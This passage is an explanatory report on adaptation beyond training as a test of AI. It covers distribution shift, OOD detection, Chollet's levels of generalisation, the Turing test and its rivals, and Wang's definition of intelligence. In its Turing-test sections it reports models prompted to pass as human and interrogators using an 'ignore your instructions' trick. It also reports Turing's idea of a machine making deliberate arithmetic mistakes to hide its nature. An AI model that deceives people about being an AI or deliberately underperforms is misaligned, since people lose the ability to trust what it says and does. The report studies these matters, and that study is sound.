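# Adaptation Beyond Training as a Test of Artificial Intelligence

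## What does it mean for a situation to lie outside a system's training?

Adaptation beyond training is a proposed criterion for artificial intelligence, based on how well a system copes with situations that neither its training nor its designers prepared it for. Its supporters give this more weight than a high score on practised tasks or the ability to pass for a person in conversation. The vocabulary comes from statistics and machine learning, where researchers developed it for the more modest purpose of describing when people can rely on a trained model.

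Machine learning produces a program by fitting it to examples. Suppose an engineer wants a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to tell cats from dogs. She collects many thousands of colour photographs, labels each one "cat" or "dog", and runs a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Her photographs might come from pet owners' phones, with a lot of sofas in the background and few animals photographed at night. The training distribution is the whole population of pictures that could have come from that source, including how often each kind of picture occurs. The photographs she collected are a sample from it, so a picture she never collected can still belong to it.

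We can now try the finished classifier on four cases. In the first, it gets new phone photographs of cats and dogs. In the second, it gets pencil drawings of them. In the third, it gets a picture of a rabbit. In the fourth, it gets ordinary cat and dog photographs but has to sort them by age, with kittens and puppies in one pile and grown animals in the other.

The new photographs are the ordinary case, and each of the later examples falls outside the program's training in a different way. The program accepts an image of a fixed size and returns one of two words. A system's decision space is the range of situations and responses that its design and training prepared it for. The program can accept a drawing scaled to the right size, and one of the two words is the correct answer, but its training included no drawings. It can also accept an image of the rabbit, but neither word is correct.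 It can't accept the request to sort by age, because it has no input for requests.

### Changes in inputs, answers and tasks

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. The data then follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes which inputs occur and how often, and the second describes which answers are correct for a given input. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution in use differs from the one in training. Splitting the distribution into these factors shows whether one or both have changed.

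The drawings change $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$, because a drawn dog is still a dog. Statisticians call this covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, uses this example, with dog photographs in training and dog drawings in the test, and predicts that the model will fail.

The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same, which is called concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of work on language, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If an input had one correct answer in training and has the opposite one in the test, it is unclear what a model should do unless it is also given the type of review.

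A milder change affects only how common each answer is. If the classifier, trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, moves to a shelter where 70% of the animals are dogs, cats and dogs look the same as before, but the best guess for a blurry picture shifts towards "dog". Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call this prior probability shift. They also complained that researchers used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts. The terminology has not become much more consistent since. "Label shift" means a change in $p(y \mid x)$ in the language survey but a change in $p(y)$ in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), so anyone comparing results has to check the formula rather than rely on the name.

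A rabbit shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is an example of semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class that training did not include. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that in such cases a model "has no hope of reaching a correct label". It will still label the rabbit "cat" or "dog", and may do so with high confidence if the rabbit has the features the model uses to tell cats from dogs.

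Sorting by age changes the task. The language survey groups this case with the mascara review, since the photographs are the same and the correct answers are different. The cases are distinct, though, because sorting by age also changes the question. How far this takes a system outside its training depends on how the system receives its instructions. A language model receives the request in a written prompt, as part of its input. As the survey points out, this turns a change of task into a change of input, which a model may be able to handle without further training. The same request can therefore lie wholly outside one system's decision space and be a slightly unusual input to another.

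### What "outside" depends on

Researchers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not come from the training distribution. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition as ambiguous and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds for only one limited sort. To make the term precise, a researcher has to specify the reference distribution, how to measure difference from it, and how much difference makes data OOD.

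The engineer who built the cat-and-dog classifier can check what it was trained on, because she has the folder of photographs. This is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the web, particularly when its makers do not disclose the data. Researchers have found two ways around this problem. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how work on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, stopped using the training data as the reference. Instead, a picture counts as outside if its subject is not among the classes the user has named. A rabbit is then "out-of-distribution" for a user who typed "cat, dog", even if the training data contained many rabbits. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead controls the training data, by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that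 should contain no spelling mistakes, so typos should be new to the model.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an input's improbability is not enough to classify it as strange, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Suppose the most normal 95% of cases count as inside. On a standard bell curve, the natural choice is to keep the values between about −1.96 and 1.96. But removing only the thin strip between −0.063 and 0.063, where values are most common, also leaves 95%, as do infinitely many other choices. Choosing the region of highest probability density does not resolve this, because density depends on how the data are represented. If every value is replaced by its percentile, all values become equally dense, even though no information has been lost.

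A rare input can still come from the training distribution. Li and colleagues use an example in which the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the foreign data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is very rare in training, but it is still some 3,000 times likelier under the training curve than under the foreign one. A value of 1.5 is about thirty times more common in training than −3, yet it is likelier under the foreign curve. Low probability under the training distribution is therefore not enough to determine whether an input came from elsewhere without some idea of what the other distribution is like.

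In practice, a detector gives each input a score and flags it as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors take the score from the classifier itself, using its confidence or internal features. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based score separated the dogs from the familiar images at 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had not learned features that distinguish cats from dogs because telling cats from trucks didn't require them. Confidence scores also did poorly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, they accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

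Adding a third answer, "anything else", only partly fixed the problem when the same researchers tried it. Their network sorted keyboards from porcupines and had cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that category but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like a porcupine than like a cup.

### The convex hull

A geometric definition seems to give a clearer boundary. Each picture can be represented as a point, with one coordinate for every number in the image. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull requires interpolation, and one outside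 requires extrapolation. A common belief was that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that with data such as images practically every new point is outside. They start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. For large $d$, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless $N$ exceeds roughly

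$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

At 100 dimensions, the required number is already about eleven trillion examples. A colour photograph of 150 by 150 pixels has 67,500 dimensions, and the required number would have more than ten thousand digits. Photographs are not spread evenly through a ball, so the paper also tested real image collections, and found the same sharp fall in the share of new images inside the hull. The fall also appeared in the 512 numbers that a standard network uses to summarise a picture. With ten of those numbers, 90% of test images from the large ImageNet collection lay inside the hull of the training images. With twenty, 26% did, and with thirty, 1%.

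Networks still classify many of these test images correctly. The engineer's new phone photographs, which the classifier handles well, fall outside the hull along with the drawings, which it may not handle well. Because the hull excludes almost everything, it is not much use for deciding what is new.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that this uses the wrong space. He took networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, and compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer to eight, sometimes four, without losing accuracy. In that smaller space, most test points did fall inside the hull. The two results are compatible, because a curved line winding through many dimensions has a hull of many dimensions, and Bonnasse-Gahot in effect straightens the curve before drawing the hull. But whether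 an image falls inside the hull then depends on the choice of space, and even in his preferred space, closeness to training examples predicted success better than hull membership did.

A situation may also differ from the training data in a direction along which the data never varied. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) distinguishes this from extrapolation. If every animal in the engineer's folder were fully grown, age would roughly be such a direction, and a kitten would be outside the training data in this sense. Generalising in such a direction can still work. For example, a lamp casts a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge on a wall, and from that flat curve one can infer the whole cone of light in the room. Ord suspects that such guesses succeed mainly when the whole is simpler than the slice, as it is with the cone.

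### Coping, adapting and being repaired

If the classifier keeps sorting correctly when the drawings arrive, because it relies more on outlines than on fur, it is robust, meaning that its performance holds up without any change to the system. If its accuracy drops but then recovers because the program revises itself as it receives corrections on the first few dozen drawings, it has adapted. If the engineer instead notices the complaints, collects drawings, retrains the program and releases a new version, the product improves, but the engineer has done the adapting rather than the program.

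Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) insist on this last distinction in *Introduction to open-world AI*. They study novelty, meaning changes in the world that violate a designer's assumptions, including unstated ones. They require an agent to recognise such changes and adjust to them quickly and by itself. Self-driving fleets don't meet this requirement, because developers use data collected by the cars to retrain and update the software.

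The line is less sharp for language models. A model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If adaptation means that a system changes its own behaviour, in-context learning counts, even though the model doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation.

A system trained to notice novelty can also become worse at coping with it. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about foreign images, it got better at flagging most kinds of them, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

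### Counting what the developer knew

So far, "new" has meant new to the system. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that it can also mean new to both the system and its developers. He calls the ability to handle the first kind of situation system-centric generalisation, and the ability to handle the second developer-aware generalisation.

A program with no training shows why the difference matters. Suppose the engineer discards her classifier, studies a thousand photographs, and writes rules by hand, such as "slit pupils and a short muzzle mean cat". The program has never processed a picture, so every photograph is new to it by the system-centric standard, and it would earn credit for correctly classifying even the thousand she studied. The developer-aware standard treats those thousand as the program's own past and gives credit only for other photographs.

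This has happened with real intelligence tests. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind psychologists set for people. Chollet notes that a developer who has the test can work out the abstract form of the problems and write the solution into the code. The developer has then solved the test, and the program carries out the solution. A learning system can benefit in the same way, though less visibly, from what its makers build into it. In theory, one can get the developer-aware measure by treating the developer as part of the system. This is difficult in practice because an engineer's knowledge of cats, unlike a set of training photographs, is hard to quantify.

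Chollet also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. At the bottom there is none. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible position faces no uncertainty, and neither does a sorting procedure with a proof that it is correct, so nothing can be new to them in the relevant sense. Local generalisation covers new cases from a known distribution, within a fixed task or a well-defined set of them. The cat-and-dog classifier with its new phone photographs belongs here. (Chollet also calls this level "robustness", a different use of the word from the one above.)

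Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the developer could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation, and that only humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, showed extreme generalisation. In his view, humans can handle situations that are new to them as individuals and situations that are new to the species, with evolution treated as the developer. Individuals adjust quickly to unfamiliar situations, and people today manage situations that never arose during human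 evolution.

These levels are qualitative; Chollet attempts a formula later in the same paper. They also share the difficulty of depending on what developers anticipated, because local generalisation includes tolerance of anticipated disturbances. If two engineers shipped identical classifiers with identical scores on pencil drawings, but only one had expected drawings, her classifier's performance would count as local generalisation and the other's as something more.

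## Why test a machine on the unforeseen instead of on conversation?

The idea of testing a machine with situations its maker did not provide for is older than the computer. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and imitated their actions as well as was practically possible, and he gave two ways to tell them from real people, by their language and by their actions. A machine might utter words when someone touched it in a certain spot, but it would never arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. It might also do several things as well as people or better, just as a clock keeps time better than we do, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

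Descartes based this on the claim that reason is "a universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanical part needs a specific arrangement for each action. He thought life presents too many situations for any machine, in practice, to contain enough arrangements for all of them. In this report's terms, he thought no builder could make a machine's decision space as wide as life. On this view a long list of successes proves little, because each may have its own mechanism. Scholars disagree about what he wanted the two tests to detect. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* challenges the standard reading, which holds that they detect a faculty of reason and that Descartes badly underestimated how well machines could imitate people.

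### Turing's game and Lady Lovelace's objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) kept the language test and dropped the test of action. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides looks and voices, but the interrogator can ask about poetry, arithmetic, chess or almost anything else. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

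Turing also answers Descartes's point about parts in his paper, although he does not mention Descartes. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough memory, enough speed and the right program, it can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. It therefore needs a new program for each kind of action, but no new part. Someone still has to write the programs. Turing estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might write enough by hand for a machine to play the imitation game, and thought that "some more expeditious method" was desirable.

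Ada Lovelace had raised a related difficulty in the 1840s, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing granted that the machines she knew about gave no evidence of originality, but he answered two variants of her objection. Some critics might say that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that a person's original work may also have grown out of what they were taught. Others might say that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that machines surprised him frequently, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from the facts they know.

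Turing's reply about surprise is weak, because even a very simple program can be unpredictable. He had himself written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to study its replies and predict what it would do with a number they had not tried. His better reply comes near the end of the paper, where he proposes writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be odd to insist that the machine could do only what somebody knew how to order. This reply concerns where an ability came from, as does Chollet's distinction between a system's own generalisation and its developers' foresight.

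### The table of replies

The case against conversation as a test of general ability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that only looks up its replies in a fixed table could pass.
2. A builder who knows that the test is a conversation can optimise a machine for conversation, or for fooling judges.
3. A pass therefore does not show that the machine would cope with anything else.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made the point about tables in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block gave it its best-known form in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Block first tried to repair the test, because human judges might reject an intelligent machine whose style seems machine-like or accept a mindless one. His example of the second error was ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody",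 it ranks "father" above "everybody" and responds with a question about what else comes to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as a disposition to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then imagined a machine that meets even this definition. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that opens with it and prints the next line. It answers each later remark by finding a conversation that opens with everything said so far. All its replies are sensible, but Block concluded that the intelligence behind them belongs to the programmers.

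This machine is the extreme case of preparation without adaptation. Its makers foresaw everything anyone could say to it during the hour, and after the hour it has nothing left to print. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but disputes the reason. The paper holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals the lack, without anyone having to look at its inner workings.

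The table would also be impossibly large. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran five-minute games with a median of eight messages, of which about four would come from the interrogator. Suppose that each of these is 60 characters long, and that ordinary English leaves about one binary choice per character, which is close to Shannon's estimate. There are then $2^{60}$ possible messages, and the table needs a reply for every sequence of four:

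$$\left(2^{60}\right)^4 = 2^{240} \approx 2 \times 10^{72}$$

The Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. In the fifteen-minute games that Jones and Bergen also ran, a typical conversation had 22 messages. If the interrogator sends eleven of them, the table needs about $5 \times 10^{198}$ entries, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. This count leaves out interrogators who type nonsense. If they can type any of the 95 characters on a keyboard, up to the experiment's limit of 300 per message, a table for just four messages has about $10^{2373}$ entries.

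The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of reasoning in his paper "There can be no Turing-test-passing memorizing machines". Whether it defeats the argument depends on what the test is for. Block reads Turing as defining intelligence by behaviour, and a definition fails if there is a counterexample even in principle. But someone who treats a pass only as evidence about a real machine can ignore the table, because no real machine contains one. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Jones and Bergen tested, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they hold about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, far too few to store the table, so when the model holds a sensible conversation, it must be working out replies that nobody stored.

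### Building for the test

Real programs support the premise about optimisation, so it does not depend on an impossible machine. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that attempts to pass the Turing Test had become shallow symbol manipulation designed to trick people. They blamed the structure of the game, which rewards tricks. Riedl, in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014), noted that programs that did well in contests fooled judges for short periods, partly by evading their questions.

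Language models raise the same worry in a different form. Nobody has to write tricks for them, but the text they learn from includes people's conversations, so chatting is among the tasks they have been trained on most. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested in 2013 that the data then on the internet, combined with "some reasonably cunning algorithms", might be enough to carry on a conversation as well as a human. If so, passing a conversation test would show that the machine was competent in one very large but familiar domain.

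Jones and Bergen's experiment is the best evidence on what passing the test involves. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with one person and one machine, both trying to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human, so 50% means people could not tell the difference.

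The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and used slang. ELIZA served to check that interrogators were paying attention. The later fifteen-minute study used 205 new online participants and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

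| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online participants, 5 min | Online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |

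Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real person in 73% of its five-minute games overall. This win rate is far above the 30% implied by Turing's forecast of 70% correct identification. GPT-4.5 exceeded 30% overall even with the basic prompt, winning 36% of its games, while ELIZA fell short at 23%.

The persona prompt that the experimenters supplied made a large difference. They had tried five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study and kept the best combination. People therefore did part of the adjusting, as the engineer does when she retrains her classifier after drawings arrive. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so. Jones and Bergen don't think this invalidates the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some programming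 or instruction, and that slang alone could not have won, because a machine gets to 50% only by seeming more human than half of the people it competes with. Both points seem right if the question is whether the model can imitate a person. For adaptation, though, it matters that the models had been told they were in a Turing test and still did much worse until somebody described a suitable character.

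Interrogators mostly kept to familiar topics, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, and Jones and Bergen point out that training data contain much writing about such experiences. Interrogators did best when they said something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or used a stock trick against language models, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. This is what one would expect if the models were weaker outside ordinary conversation. But few interrogators tried these tactics, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that those who did may simply have been better at the game.

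### Tests of origination

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a test that a machine could not pass through tricks, and they drew on Lady Lovelace's ideas to design it. An artificial agent passes their Lovelace test if it produces some output, such as a story, through a process it can repeat rather than a hardware fluke, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced that output.

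This makes the result depend on the designer's ignorance instead of an interrogator's judgment. Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass, because anyone able to build an agent could also explain what it did, given enough time. Even with a learning system, the designer could work out which data had led to the output. This is less clear for modern neural networks, whose developers can describe the training procedure in full but often cannot say why a model wrote one sentence instead of another. Whether such a model passes therefore depends on how detailed the explanation must be. A model that passes today would also fail once researchers had learned to explain it, even if the model itself had not changed. And as Turing's number program shows, an output can be hard to explain without being at all intelligent.

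Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, doesn't require anyone to be ignorant. A human evaluator chooses a type of artifact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and the girl he loves has to save the world with help from a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is the right type and meets every constraint, but it doesn't have to be better than an unskilled person's work. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average human.

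The test also gives a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds one at a time until the agent fails. If evaluator $i$ sees the first failure at $n_i$ constraints, and there are $|H|$ evaluators, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_i n_i$$

Riedl describes this score as the mean number of challenges passed, although by his definitions an agent that first fails at the fifth challenge has passed four. The test sets no score at which an agent counts as intelligent, so it can only compare agents.

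Lovelace 2.0 needs a judge to invent the constraints and to decide whether the agent has met them. The rules can be public, but the agent's builder must not know the constraints in advance. Riedl relied on the number of possible combinations of constraints to make the test "Google-proof". In 2014 he wrote that no story generator could pass, mainly because most needed somebody to describe the story's world beforehand. Today's language models write the talking-cat story easily. An evaluator can still add constraints until a model fails, but a new combination may be made entirely of familiar parts, and then it doesn't take the model very far from what it was trained on.

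### Going outside the domain of competence

In 2013 Armstrong proposed a test for "no domains of stupidity". It required only that a machine not perform stupidly in a new environment, because the no free lunch theorems rule out an algorithm that succeeds in every possible one. In his view the Turing test was always an attempt to catch a machine being stupid. It works only if there are too many possible conversations for a builder to cover, and he doubted that there are. He therefore wanted the examiner to find out what the machine is competent at, test it on something else without announcing the test beforehand, and feel free to change the rules or even cheat.

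The questions must therefore stay secret. Armstrong wrote that he could certainly craft an algorithm to ace them if he had them in advance. Chollet's later ARC puzzles also keep some items secret. Because Armstrong didn't define "stupidly", the proposal also needs a judge to decide what counts, and it needs an examiner who knows where the machine's competence ends.

Readers objected that humans would fail too, since people do badly in unfamiliar settings as ordinary as hunting for a typing error in a web page's code. Armstrong agreed that people are stupid in many domains, and that groups of people with computers and enough time are less so. He concluded that general intelligence comes in degrees. He also conceded that his test was unfair to machines, because it was meant to make a pass trustworthy even if some machines that deserved to pass would fail. But if generality comes in degrees,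 a single stupid performance is only weak evidence that a machine lacks it. An examiner would need a way to count domains and weigh failures, which the proposal does not supply.

Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, tries to do without the judge by defining the new ability in terms of information. He divides what a system contains into functional information, which enables it to do something, and non-functional information, which it holds but cannot use. Someone who follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters without understanding them has the rules as functional information, while the meaning of the characters is non-functional. General intelligence, for Mappouras, is the ability to turn some of the second into the first. If $F$ is the system's functional information and $i$ is the new piece, then

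$$F' = F \cup i, \qquad i \cap F = \emptyset$$

His example is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. Turing knew how the machine worked and had the intercepted messages, but decoding took too long. He noticed that certain phrases, such as weather reports, kept recurring, and focused on them. The phrases had been in the messages all along, but they became functional information once he saw how to use them.

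A valid test must satisfy three rules. The system must already hold the information needed for the task but be unable to use it. That information must not be part of the system's functional information. During the test, the only outside input the system may receive is whether each attempt passed or failed. The system passes if, after some number of attempts, it can solve the task consistently from then on, so a lucky guess does not count. Passing any one such test is enough to show general intelligence, but failing one does not directly show its absence.

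Mappouras's pass condition improves on the other proposals because it doesn't depend on a judge's taste or on baffling the system's designer. But the tester has to know what the system could already do. Reading the code is enough for a small program, but if a model was trained on a large part of the web, the tester would have to establish that it didn't already contain a usable version of the solution. Mappouras's rules don't provide a way to do this. If the tester can't establish it, the model could pass by recalling a solution rather than discovering one.

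The threshold also looks too low. Imagine a program that holds a long text file with a four-digit door code somewhere in it. The program has no way to identify the code, so it tries every run of four digits, receives only pass or fail as feedback, and saves the one that works. The code was in its non-functional information, and it can now open the door every time. Under the three rules as they stand, it would count as generally intelligent, although its programmer foresaw the whole procedure. To exclude it, Mappouras would need a condition on how the system finds the new information, or on how varied the tasks must be.

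### What a free interrogator can do

The interrogator in Turing's test can ask follow-up questions, an advantage over these proposals that is easy to miss when contests consist of small talk. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it parrot-fashion. He imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then brings up Christmas and Mr Pickwick, and the machine has to explain why a typical winter's day is not like Christmas. Each question depends on the last answer, so a builder can't prepare a machine for the sequence by preparing it for the topics. An interrogator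 can also invent a game on the spot, explain its rules and ask for a move, which brings much of Armstrong's test into the conversation.

Several recent papers defend the Turing test in this way. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes updating it with standard conditions and richer interactions, and argues that a well-designed version would require ability across diverse tasks as well as fluent conversation. Jones and Bergen similarly argue that most benchmarks are narrow and fixed, so a high score may reflect memorisation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that critics have the wrong target. Turing's text contains several variants of the game, which suggests that he meant it to illustrate an argument about machine intelligence, and practical contests emerged only in the early 1990s. On that reading, programs that trick contest judges count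 against the contests but not against his argument.

Comparing the machine with people also means the examiner doesn't have to define intelligence. Turing's standard is a human answering the same unexpected questions in the same conversation, so nobody has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises another argument that avoids a definition: humans clearly have general intelligence, a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and people can recognise such cases without an exact boundary. The other proposals all need a substitute for the definition, whether the designer's bafflement, the evaluator's satisfaction, an intuitive sense of stupidity or an inventory of functional information.

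But the human standard also penalises a machine for being unlike us. Turing wrote that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a person pretending to be a machine, and that a machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from people. He counted only a pass as evidence. To pass, however, a machine has to hide what it does better than people. Turing's imaginary machine takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. He explains later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

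The freedom to ask anything also helps only if the interrogator uses it well. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not set unfamiliar problems, and the study did not use experts or reward accuracy, though Jones and Bergen suggest doing both in future tests. A skilled interrogator with an hour and a supply of invented problems would learn far more about how a machine copes with the unforeseen. But to compare machines, that interrogator would need problems of similar difficulty, a consistent way of marking answers, and, before long, a definition of what the problems were meant to measure.

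## Can intelligence be defined as adaptation?

The French psychologist Alfred Binet built a test to find out which Paris schoolchildren needed special classes. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) put one faculty above all the others. He called it judgment and, among other names, good sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". He tried to separate it from schooling, so his examiners gave children nothing to read or write and no task that rote learning could solve. He also distinguished it from memory, and classed one girl he knew as an imbecile, then a clinical term, even though her memory was far better than his own.

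Binet's tests gave children little chance to adapt, though. Each took about two minutes, and some of the easiest asked a child to follow a lighted match with the eyes or tell chocolate from a block of wood. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) call tests of one-off problems static. They contrast these with dynamic tests, in which the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and the person has to use it on the next problem.

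Adaptation nevertheless became a standard part of the definition. Sternberg and Kaufman report in *Human Abilities* that experts at a 1921 symposium emphasised the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. Legg and Hutter quote a definition from the psychologist Rudolf Pintner that requires adaptation to "relatively new situations in life".

Sternberg and Gastel (1989) regard dealing with relative novelty as a particularly crucial part of human intelligence and are interested in tasks of intermediate novelty. In one of their examples, the solver has to assume that dinosaurs are a kind of fruit juice, then continue the series "substance, liquid, drink, fruit juice" with brontosaurus, coffee, vegetable or glass. The answer is brontosaurus. The solver already knows all the words and can see that each one names a kind of the thing before it, so the novelty lies in reasoning from a premise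 she knows to be false.

An examiner would learn nothing from a totally new task. Suppose a solver sees an unknown symbol and must choose which of four other unknown symbols belongs after it, with no examples, explanation or feedback. Nothing the solver has learned applies, so anyone, however intelligent, would have to guess and would be right about one time in four. At the other extreme, a task that people have practised until they know the answer tests only their memory of it. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) define a problem's novelty by how far the solver's own knowledge and skills apply to it, so the same puzzle can be routine for one person and totally new to another.

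### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition he has defended since 1995. A system has insufficient knowledge if it has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and insufficient resources if it has such a procedure but not enough time to run it.

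The system has to work with a fixed capacity for processing information. New tasks can arrive at any moment, each with a deadline or some other time pressure, and they can be about anything, as long as they come in a form the system can take in. Wang insists on the word "insufficient" because a system with merely limited resources could accept only the tasks it can already do, and then it would never have to leave its decision space.

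Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that stays constant, even a very high one. The cat-and-dog classifier would count as unintelligent once the engineer stopped training it, however accurate it was. According to Wang, adaptation helps when the world changes, but not so fast or radically that past experience is no longer a guide. In a static world a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable world nothing works.

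Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. If a system adjusts sensibly to its past experience and the future turns out differently, it has still adapted, even if the adjustment makes things worse. An example from Legg and Hutter supports this. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By round 13 any intelligent player says yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

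This seems right about intelligence, but it makes intelligence harder to test, because an examiner who sees only behaviour has to score results. The obvious remedy is to score results over many situations, so that this kind of luck averages out.

### Universal intelligence

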